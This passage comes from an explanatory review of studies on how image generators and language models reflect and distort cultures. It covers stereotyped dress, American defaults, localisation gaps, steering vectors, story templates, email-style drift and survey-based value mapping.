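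The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. It was also higher for poorer countries, reaching 53.3% in the World Bank's low-income group. When Gemini drew couples from the Middle East and North Africa cooking at home, 19 of the 21 pictures showed traditional dress.

These figures are not error rates, because many men in Saudi Arabia wear a thobe on an ordinary day and Alsudais had no figures for what people in each country wear when they cook. Sport is a better test because a long robe is a poor choice for football anywhere. Of the 824 pictures of football and jogging, 15.9% showed someone taking part in impractical clothes. The rate was higher for the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro (18.2%), than for DALL-E 3 (13.6%).

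Alsudais also checked how often OpenAI's prompt revision had added the word "traditional" for DALL-E 3:

| Activity | Pictures with traditional dress (both models) | Revised prompts with "traditional" (DALL-E 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 44.7% | 88.5% |
| Drinking coffee in a café | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Playing football | 23.3% | 4.3% |
| Jogging | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Working from home | 12.1% | 1.0% |

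Overall, the word "traditional" was in 50.3% of the revised prompts behind pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. Much of this gap could come from the cooking prompts, which had the highest rates of both the word and the dress, so it isn't strong evidence that prompt revision caused the dress. The word can also describe the food, as in one revised prompt that put a Saudi couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and had them prepare "a traditional Saudi dish". The word is too rare in the football prompts to explain most of the robes in those pictures, so other added words or the image model must be responsible for them.

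With a single picture per combination, the result for any one country could be luck. Alsudais generated five pictures of one country's footballers with each model, and nine of the ten showed traditional, impractical clothes. This suggests that the result for that country was not luck, but it doesn't test the results for the others.

Automatic scoring can make the problem worse. Alsudais used CLIP, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini to rate how well each picture matched its prompt. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although no prompt had asked for it. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 80.0 with traditional dress and 74.4 without. When Alsudais removed the country from the prompt, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave slightly higher scores to pictures without traditional dress. These models count traditional dress as evidence that a picture shows the right country. A service that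 picks the highest-scoring of several pictures could therefore favour those with traditional dress.

### Exoticism

Exoticism means exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy, and keeping them even when the prompt calls for something else. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) looked for it in pictures of people from 16 countries. Between March and May 2025, they had Stable Diffusion XL draw "a person from Mexico", for example, and then a person from Mexico cooking, hiking, flying or at work. They used CLIP to turn the pictures into lists of numbers and measure their similarity, which should be low if the activity determines what people wear.

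It averaged 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, where it ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. The outputs showed Americans wearing aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. They showed Papua New Guineans shirtless, with face paint and ornaments, whether buying groceries or sitting on a plane, and Mexicans in sombreros at home, at work and on hikes.

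The score covers the whole picture, so repeated backgrounds or faces would also raise it. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the differences to clothing because they also looked through the pictures. They describe the sample as 25 images per prompt in the main text but as 480 prompts run twice in the appendix, so it is unclear how precise the averages are. Still, the lowest average among the 13 countries is far above the highest among the other three, which is 0.42.

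The low scores for the United States and Australia apply only to the people these models draw by default, and the models can still exoticise a minority when the prompt names one. When Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous", the models drew Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear even when the prompt asked for caps. They had drawn Americans in parliament sitting in chairs in a chamber, but they drew Indigenous Americans in parliament around a fire.

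Other models can also repeat a country's clothing across topics. *Culture in Action* lists batik among the three most exaggerated features for Indonesia in scenes of both celebrating and eating. For celebrations in Iran, the list includes minarets in every scene.

### How American the default looks

The low markedness of the United States appears in the text of revised prompts, and *Exposing Blindspots* (October 2025) found a similar default in the pictures made by five open image models. Its prompts named China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria, the United States or no country. They covered 36 subjects, such as a bride and groom, a chef or a house, each in a traditional version, a modern version and one with no period.

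The researchers sorted each model's pictures into clusters of similar images and compared how two countries' pictures were spread across the clusters:

proximity = 2s(1 − d) / (s + 1 − d)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two countries' cluster shares, and d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical. The formula is the harmonic mean of s and 1 − d, so a low value of either lowers the result more than it would with the arithmetic mean used in WORLDVIEW.

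The closest pair was pictures from prompts naming the United States and pictures from prompts naming no country, at 0.892. China and South Korea came next at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the order of the three pairs means little. Pictures made without naming a country seem to resemble American ones about as much as the models' pictures of China resemble their pictures of South Korea. The method is also coarse, since it reduces each picture to two numbers before sorting it.

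A separate problem is that the models barely distinguish China from Korea, or Kenya from Nigeria. A user in Seoul who asks for a picture of a Korean wedding may get clothes from a neighbouring country, and some pictures for Nigeria had safari scenery.

The default was modern as well as American. In all five models, pictures of the United States and pictures with no country named leaned towards the modern versions of the prompts. For the other five countries, the lean was small and almost never statistically significant. Naming Kenya or India therefore does not reliably make these models' pictures look old-fashioned, but it does remove the default modern slant.

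### Edits that add flags and colours

*Exposing Blindspots* also tested models that edit an existing image. In one experiment, the researchers told two of these models to transform a picture into the style of another country. The models kept the layout and poses but changed few of the details that would place the scene elsewhere, such as clothes, signs and local architecture. Qwen-Image-Edit often added national symbols or shifted the colours towards those associated with the country, and some edits simply laid a flag over the scene. People usually kept their original skin tone and features when the target was a country in Africa or Asia.

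Scenes moved to other countries often came out as drawings or paintings, while those moved to the United States still looked like photographs. The word "style" in the instruction may be partly responsible, because it can suggest changing the colours and brushwork, but the American edits used the same word. The researchers judged these pictures by eye and give no rates, so the experiment shows what kinds of shortcut the models take but not how often they take them.

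Another experiment asked models to add a background, text in the local script, food, clothes and accessories to a plain green mannequin, one element at a time. This leaves less room for shortcuts, because a model can't substitute a flag for legible text. The text was often gibberish, and picture quality fell as the edits accumulated.

Repeating an edit did not help in a third experiment, where the models were told five times in a row to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, rose by 0.7% on average, but ratings by people from the countries concerned mostly fell steeply. With FLUX.1 Kontext, they fell by 63% for Nigeria and 69% for the United States. The ratings combine picture quality with cultural accuracy, and American scenes deteriorated as badly as Nigerian ones, so much of the fall probably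 reflects picture quality lost through repeated editing.

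## How language models infer which society they are writing for

When a prompt names no country, its language is often the best clue to which society the answer should suit, but models do not always use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had the right information but did not apply it until the prompt named the country.

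Explicit localisation means adapting to a society that the prompt names, while implicit localisation means adapting to one that the prompt only hints at, usually through the language used. People can make a mistake similar to the models' when asked what colour pumpkins are. Japanese speakers learning English often answer "green" in English, although they know that American pumpkins are orange.

### The explicit–implicit gap

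Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, one American and one from Bangladesh, France, Russia or Turkey. Some questions asked the model to guess the user's name or city, and others were about things like food, traditions and laws. Each question had four versions. Here is one for Turkey, where the possible answers were rakı and whiskey:

| | Country not stated | Country stated |
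|---|---|---|
| English | Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink? | I live in Turkey. Around here, what is the most common alcoholic drink? |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The same two sentences in Turkish |

The explicit–implicit localisation gap compares the English version that states the country with the local-language version that doesn't:

gap = P(local answer | country + English question) − P(local answer | translated question)

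For most models the gap was above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bengali in Aya 8B, even though Aya is a multilingual model. Since no score can exceed 100%, Aya gave the Bangladeshi answer at most 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Larger models in the same family had smaller gaps: 22 points for Gemma 2 27B against 35 for the 9B version, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B against 37 for the 8B version.

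GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because it often refused to answer. When the prompt gave no country, it declined 64% of questions about the user's city and 32% of those about the user's name. Refusing to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable, so part of GPT-4o's gap may reflect caution.

### How much of the gap is weak language skill

The formula both adds the country and switches from the local language to English. A model with poor Bengali could therefore have a large gap even if it always correctly inferred which society the user meant.

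Veselovsky and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When they put a single word such as "baklava" or "rickshaw" before the question, the gap shrank greatly. One word can indicate which country the question is about without improving the model's Turkish or Bengali.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, measured the effect of language skill directly. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions needed local knowledge and others did not. The researchers first estimated each model's ability θ, separately for each language and type of question, from

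P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where b is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then compared abilities:

- global gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- local gap = the same difference on questions about the local culture
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap measures language skill. Subtracting it from the local gap leaves the knowledge gap, which is any advantage the local language gives on local topics. The average global gap was −0.79, so a model that answered 80% of equally hard questions correctly in English would answer about 64% correctly in the local language. But the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the model and language combinations that Zhang and colleagues highlight, so the local language usually helped models to retrieve local knowledge. In weaker models,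 poor language skill hid this benefit.

The four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the local questions better in the local language than in English. If a model at this level made the pumpkin mistake, it would probably be because it was answering for the wrong society, rather than because of poor Japanese. Zhang and colleagues did not test how models choose a society, since their prompts named the country in both languages. They also assume that a question is equally hard after translation. If the English versions lost helpful wording, the knowledge gap would look larger than it is.

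### American answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* tests what newer models assume when language is the only clue. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. Some American answers are also correct elsewhere (Indonesia's drinking age is 21 too), so the researchers measured only the excess:

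US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from the local answers

For the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4, and the tests also covered GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The American answers took several forms:

| What the model did | Share of responses | Example |
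|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" country code, it listed South Korea, the US and Japan |
| Chose a local answer that matches the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gave 911, which is right for Mexico but not Spain |
| Replaced the local answer | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gave the date of the American one |
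| Used the US only as a comparison | 1.4% | Asked about Spanish verbs, it compared them with English ones |

The most common problem is that models mention the United States unnecessarily, which is less serious than describing the wrong country's constitution to a French user.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that larger models had more US bias, whereas the gap that Veselovsky and colleagues measured shrank with model size. The two results are compatible because the tests reward different behaviour. Veselovsky and colleagues' test makes a model choose one answer, such as rakı or whiskey. Mor-Lan and colleagues' test lets it list answers for several countries, and the bias score counts the American answer wherever it appears in the list. Further training to follow instructions also made models list more answers, and this increase correlated almost perfectly with the rise in US bias (r = 0.95).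 Part of the rise in bias may be an artefact, since a longer list is more likely to include the American answer and the expected share is not adjusted for list length.

The bias also depended on the topic. It was 0.07 for leisure and culture and roughly 0.23 to 0.30 for government, infrastructure and language. For example, a user who writes in Korean may be more likely to get an American answer to a question about phone codes than to one about sports.

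A model that avoids American answers still has to choose between the countries that share a language. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Countries with more speakers generally did better, but population explained only about 41% of the variation.

### Recognising the country but not using it

A model needs to infer the user's country and then give an answer that suits it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write this as

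P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) P(B | X)

Given a conversation X, an ideal model would consider how likely each answer y is for each possible country B, and weight that likelihood by the probability that the user comes from B.

To test the two steps separately, the researchers wrote conversations in English with clues to one of ten countries, such as the French shop Fnac or a local phone number format. The user then asked about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in a picture. An answer counted as correct if it used the right unit, even if the number was wrong.

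After one clue, the best model in each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. The share of answers in the right unit was 30% to 60% without any clues and rose much more slowly with each clue. Models could evidently recognise a French user and still answer in a unit that French people do not use. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Qwen and Gemma models, but smaller models still lagged.

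Without clues about the user's country, the models that guessed one mostly guessed the United States. But they mostly used metric units, and Gemini gave every price in dollars. That combination fits Ecuador better than the United States, so a model's defaults may not match the society it names as the user's.

Units are an easy test because each country has a clear standard, whereas there is no single right way to write a wedding speech. Gender roles are also less clear-cut than units. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns fairly well when a prompt asks about them directly. When the models expressed these patterns indirectly in generated media, six of the eight shifted towards men. The shift was larger with prompts in local languages than with English prompts that named the country, and largest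 in Hindi.

### What it costs to state the country

If the language of a prompt is not enough to show which society the user lives in, the user can name the country, for example by writing "I live in Turkey". Veselovsky and colleagues used 24 prompts, including one for a story about a boy and his kite, to test how this changes longer texts. They generated 30 responses to each prompt with and without the country and measured how similar the responses were.

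Stating the country made the texts more alike in all five models tested. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Some increase is unavoidable, because thirty stories about boys in Turkey have more in common than thirty stories about boys anywhere.

The texts also became more stereotyped when the country was named, according to pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o. For Gemma 2 9B, stereotype scores rose from 0.003–0.011 without the country to 0.125–0.403 with it. The highest score was for the United States, so the problem is not confined to countries that the models know less well. The comparison favours texts written without the country, since a story with no cultural detail cannot contain many cultural clichés. Naming a country also makes generated images more stereotyped, for example by adding pyramids or chalets.

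### Finding where a model chooses the local answer

A language model processes text through a series of layers. After each layer, it has an internal state for every word, which is a long list of numbers. Activation patching copies one of these states from one run of the model into another to see what information it carries. Veselovsky and colleagues used it on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers:

1. They gave the model a question in Russian about a common local name, with the options A (George) and B (Sergey), and saved its internal state at the end of the prompt after a particular layer.
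2. They asked the same question in English, with the options numbered 1 and 2. Left alone, the model would answer 1, for George.
3. During the English run, they replaced the state at the same layer with the saved Russian one and let the model finish.
4. They repeated this for each layer.

Because the two runs label their options differently, the answer shows what the model has carried over from the Russian run. An answer of 1 means the replacement had no effect, and B means the model gave the Russian run's answer unchanged. An answer of 2 means the model combined the Russian run's preference for a Russian name with the other run's numbering.

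Replacing an early layer usually left the English answer unchanged, and replacing a late one usually produced the Russian label. The answer 2 became much more likely only when the replaced layer was between about 23 and 30. When the researchers used a prompt that stated the country instead of one that differed in language, the same layers mattered, but the effect was stronger. This suggests that the model uses the same process for both kinds of clue and that language is the weaker one.

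### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal state to shift its output. Veselovsky and colleagues made one for each country by running questions with and without the sentence about where the user lives, averaging the internal states for each version and subtracting:

v = average state with the country − average state without it

As the model wrote its answer, they added the vector to the state for each new word:

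new state = h + αv

Here h is the original state and α sets the strength of the push. The prompt itself stays the same. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer, with vectors made from prompts in the local language:

| Country | Country not stated | With steering | Country stated | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 77.7% | 88.3% | 60% |
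| France | 59.7% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 25% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% | 63% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 40% |

The gains behind these averages varied widely by type of question. Steering raised the score from 43% to 80% for guessing the user's city and from 61% to 74% for names, but only from 75% to 77% on CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs. The researchers picked the layer and strength that worked best, which may have inflated the results.

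A vector made only from questions about names also helped with other topics, and one made in English worked in other languages. The model therefore seems to represent a society in a fairly general way. An average of the vectors for other countries helped too, but with only two options, it may have helped just by pushing the model away from the American answer. To check this, Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the test with five options from different countries. The average vector raised the score for Russia from 29% to 57%, but the score for France only from 23% to 29%.

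In longer texts, steering also avoided some of the drawbacks of naming the country. Steered texts were more varied than those from prompts that named the country. GPT-4o also rated them less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Some differences were small (the stereotype scores for Bengali were 0.114 and 0.125), and no people from these societies rated the texts.

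The samples that Veselovsky and colleagues print give reason to doubt GPT-4o's judgement of faithfulness. When they asked for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and the Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. When they asked for a local dish, the Russian vector produced a "traditional Ukrainian borscht". These are only a few examples, but the errors resemble those that people noticed in generated images, which showed clothes from neighbouring countries. Steering also requires access to a model's internal states, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot cannot do it.

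### Stories for 193 nationalities

A story can contain all the right names and foods without otherwise reflecting the society it depicts. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, call this templated localisation, in which the model inserts local details into a generic story. In holistic localisation, the society also shapes the plot, setting and values. A templated story about honesty might have Mark return extra change in Chicago and Biren do the same in Bangalore. In a holistic version, Biren might be a tired auto-rickshaw driver in Mumbai who turns back through the traffic to return a passenger's bag.

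Templated localisation is sometimes what the user wants. A teacher adapting a maths problem needs the sums to stay the same while the currency and the fruit change. It works less well for a wedding speech, because replacing the names and dishes does not adapt the speech to local customs about who speaks and what they say.

Bhatt and colleagues generated children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with five older models including GPT-4o mini. To find the words that mark each nationality, they scored how strongly every word w goes with each nationality c:

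association = ln[p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] / (−ln p(w, c))

A word scores 0 if it is no more common in one nationality's stories than in the others, and its score rises as it becomes more specific to that nationality's stories. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, then hid more and more of the highest-scoring words. For GPT-4o mini, the classifier was almost perfect on the complete stories (0.968, where 1 is perfect) but no better than guessing once the top 11% of words were hidden. Across the five models, this percentage ranged from 9% to 17%.

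The remaining text often followed the same pattern. For every nationality, at least one story contained "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name such as Liwei or Arjun. Children "loved to play" baseball in the United States, cricket in India and hockey in Canada. Stories for 163 nationalities included a school whose name was a word followed by "Academy" or "Elementary". For South Korea, that word was "Hanbok", the country's traditional dress.

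Bhatt and colleagues measured the resemblance by calculating the share of four-word sequences that two stories on the same topic had in common. For GPT-4o mini, the average share for stories from different countries rose from 1.6% to 2.1% when the marker words were hidden, but fell to 0.8% when the same number of random words were hidden instead. This is good evidence of shared phrasing, though about 98% of the sequences still differed with the markers hidden.

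The 9–17% result also applies only to a classifier trained on complete stories, where names and places make the task easy, so it could do well without learning subtler differences. A classifier trained with the marker words hidden might still be able to tell some nationalities apart. Stories for the same country remained more alike than stories for different countries, which Bhatt and colleagues take as a sign that some national differences survive.

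A word-level method can also miss similarities in plot and values. Two stories might both have a child lie, confess and earn forgiveness, yet share almost no phrases. Two others could open the same way but end with different morals, one praising a child for obeying an elder and the other for standing up to one. Judging whether a society's values shape a plot would require readers who know that society's stories.

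Bhatt and colleagues also checked the marker words against SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that people in different countries have rated for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the markers for 61 countries included at least one listed stereotype. The average rating was offensive for 19 of these countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. The markers included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh, while those for China included "witty" and "sophisticated".

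However, very few words matched. Australia had the highest share of stereotypes among its markers, at just under 2%, so one or two words can determine a country's average. A list of words also ignores context. "Violent" might describe a Syrian character or a storm, and a story could mention a stereotype to reject it. The result identifies countries whose stories deserve a closer reading, but it does not show that the stories are offensive.

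### Writing assistants that change people's style

When a model drafts text for a user, its assumptions about society can also affect how people write to each other. If people from different societies use the same tool, their writing styles can become more alike. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which autocomplete suggestions moved Indian writers towards American patterns. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%.

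Sakai and colleagues tested whether the influence can also run the other way. In their experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American workers each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language, such as a request for leave at short notice. They wrote the first without AI. For the others, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other. The researchers counted signs of an indirect style, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more of them. The drafts changed the count as follows:

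| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group's style changed most when the draft did not fit its usual way of writing, so the effect is not limited to Western tools changing how other people write. Unfamiliar drafts may simply have led to unfamiliar emails because, on average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The experiment did not test whether people later write differently without AI.

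The results apply only to people who chose to use the drafts, because Sakai and colleagues left out anyone who did not generate both drafts. This excluded 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who used neither draft said that they wanted the email to sound like them or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

The researchers also chose the pairs of drafts that differed most in style, so everyday drafts may have less effect. When they compared GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three wrote emails that were considerably more indirect when prompted in Japanese than in English. So a Japanese worker who asks for a draft in Japanese would probably get one closer to local habits than the direct drafts in the experiment.

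## Measuring whose values a model expresses

A model can write in a society's usual style and still assume foreign values, for example about whether adult children should obey their parents. The most common way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. In many studies, researchers use the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family, politics and trust in countries around the world since 1981. They compare the model's answers with those of people in each country.

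### From survey answers to a point on a map

The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries along two axes:

- Traditional to secular-rational values (bottom to top). Traditional societies put more weight on religion, national pride, obedience to authority and conventional family life.
- Survival to self-expression values (left to right). Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

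Societies that are closer together on the map have more similar values, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the map need not be read as a ranking.

Both positions come from the same ten questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used them to place models on the map in four steps:

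1. They took 393,536 people's answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combinations of answers that vary most from person to person.
2. They kept the two strongest combinations, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled them to match the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
3. They averaged the scores of each country's respondents, which gave one point per country.
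4. They put the ten questions to a model and applied the same weights to its answers.

The difference between a model and a country is the straight-line distance between their points:

distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Suppose a country is at (1.0, −0.5) and a model is at (2.2, 1.1). The distance between them is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. If telling the model to answer as someone from that country moves it to (1.3, −0.1), the distance falls to 0.5.

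The two combinations account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so countries close together on the map can still differ on particular questions.

### The early finding of a Western lean

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024). They told each model, in English, to answer as "an average human being", and repeated this for every model except GPT-3 with nine similar descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10). The models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied more on the traditional–secular axis.

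The researchers then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a given society. They did this for 107 countries and territories:

| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, cultural prompting | Countries where the fit improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
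| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

With the three later models, cultural prompting improved the fit for 71–81% of countries. Jordan's distance from GPT-4o, for example, fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For the other 19–29%, cultural prompting made no difference or worsened the fit. GPT-4o's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

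Some of these failures were almost inevitable, because a default answer only 0.20 from Finland has very little room to improve. But an answer 2.43 away describes Finns poorly. Finland and Switzerland were also the countries that image systems most often reduced to snow and chalets. The two results may be unrelated, but a model that exaggerates whatever it associates with a country would produce both.

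### What a national average hides

Suppose half the people in the imaginary country are at (−0.5, −2.5), in the traditional and survival part of the map, and half are at (2.5, 1.5), in the secular and self-expressive part. The national average is still (1.0, −0.5), although nobody in the country has those values.

| Distance from | Model's default | With cultural prompting | A model exactly at the average |
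|---|---|---|---|
| National average | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Traditional half | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Secular half | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| All the people, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Cultural prompting removed three quarters of the error on the usual measure, but it brought the model no closer, on average, to the country's people. The model moved towards half of them and away from the other half by the same amount, and a model with a perfect score would not resemble any of them.

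Real populations are less neatly split, but the differences within them are large. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures.

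When Yao and colleagues had language models play members of these communities, the answers varied less between demographic groups than real people's did. The models' answers were generally closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They also tended to be closer to what people believed their community valued than to what those people valued themselves, so a model can reproduce a society's beliefs about its values and miss how its members' own views differ.

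### Results from newer models

The newest map results are from September 2026. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models on 40 countries. They asked each model how a population's answers would be distributed, rather than for a single answer. Their map uses a smaller scale on which the average country is 0.40 from the centre, so these distances cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones:

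| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Average lag behind the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 years |

Naming the country cut the average distance by 61–71%, compared with 35–39% for the three GPT-4 models that Tao and colleagues tested. Newer models probably contain more information about other countries, but the two studies also chose different countries and asked the questions differently. The fit was still uneven, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Even with the country named, every model except Gemini placed countries too far towards self-expression, and the Chinese model Qwen did so most.

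Daryani and colleagues calculated the lag by finding which past survey each model's answers fitted best. The figures are rough because the surveys are several years apart. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did not bring the answers up to date. In six countries, including India and South Korea, values had moved in one direction and then back, and the four models reproduced this reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

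The way a prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country. They compared four prompts:

- the question in a local language, with no country named
- the same question with a statement that the user is from the country
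- an instruction to answer as a person from the country (cultural prompting)
- a request to predict how a person from the country would answer

They scored each answer by how much closer it came to the local survey results than the model's answer in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative score means that the answer moved further away:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Cultural prompting | Prediction |
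|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language had almost no effect, which fits the earlier evidence that the language of a prompt often has little influence on a model's answers. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. That may partly explain the good results in the study by Daryani and colleagues, since asking how a population would answer is also a request for a prediction. But ordinary users seldom ask for predictions. When someone mentions living in Egypt and then asks for advice, the request is closer to the second prompt, which had much less effect.

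Even the best scores are small. GPT-5.4's answers were initially 0.343 from the survey results, and 0.270 away when it was asked for a prediction. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question, which cannot match a population that disagrees. Gemini's score excludes the 21% of prediction questions for which it gave no usable answer.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

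*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, March 2025) tested three assumptions that such studies make, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

Stability means that a model's apparent values do not depend on trivial details of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114).

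They also tested stability indirectly, by having the models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a large effect when the letters differed in long-term or short-term outlook (effect size 0.77) and almost none when they differed in attitude to hierarchy (0.015). This is weaker evidence than the test with reversed options, because thinking through a decision can be a good reason to change it.

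Extrapolability means that a model's fit with a culture on a few issues predicts its fit on others. To test for it, researchers had models answer a questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, covering six dimensions of culture defined by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then using only some of them, and measured how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, only when most were included.

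The countries' real survey scores showed much the same pattern, so the problem comes partly from culture itself. It is hard to predict a country's attitude to leisure from its attitude to authority, and ten questions cannot represent everything its people value. Each model also answered for only 13 of the 65 countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models.

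A model is steerable if prompts can reliably make it answer as people from a given culture would. Khan and colleagues told models to answer for 15 countries and measured how far their answers were from those of real people. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94, so people's answers were still usually closer to those of people in another country than to a model's imitation.

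The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the improvements that Tao and colleagues found. The map combines ten answers into two scores, so errors on separate questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question. Their method also puts models at a disadvantage, because a national average can be 2.4 on a four-point scale, but a model that has to pick one option must answer 2 or 3.

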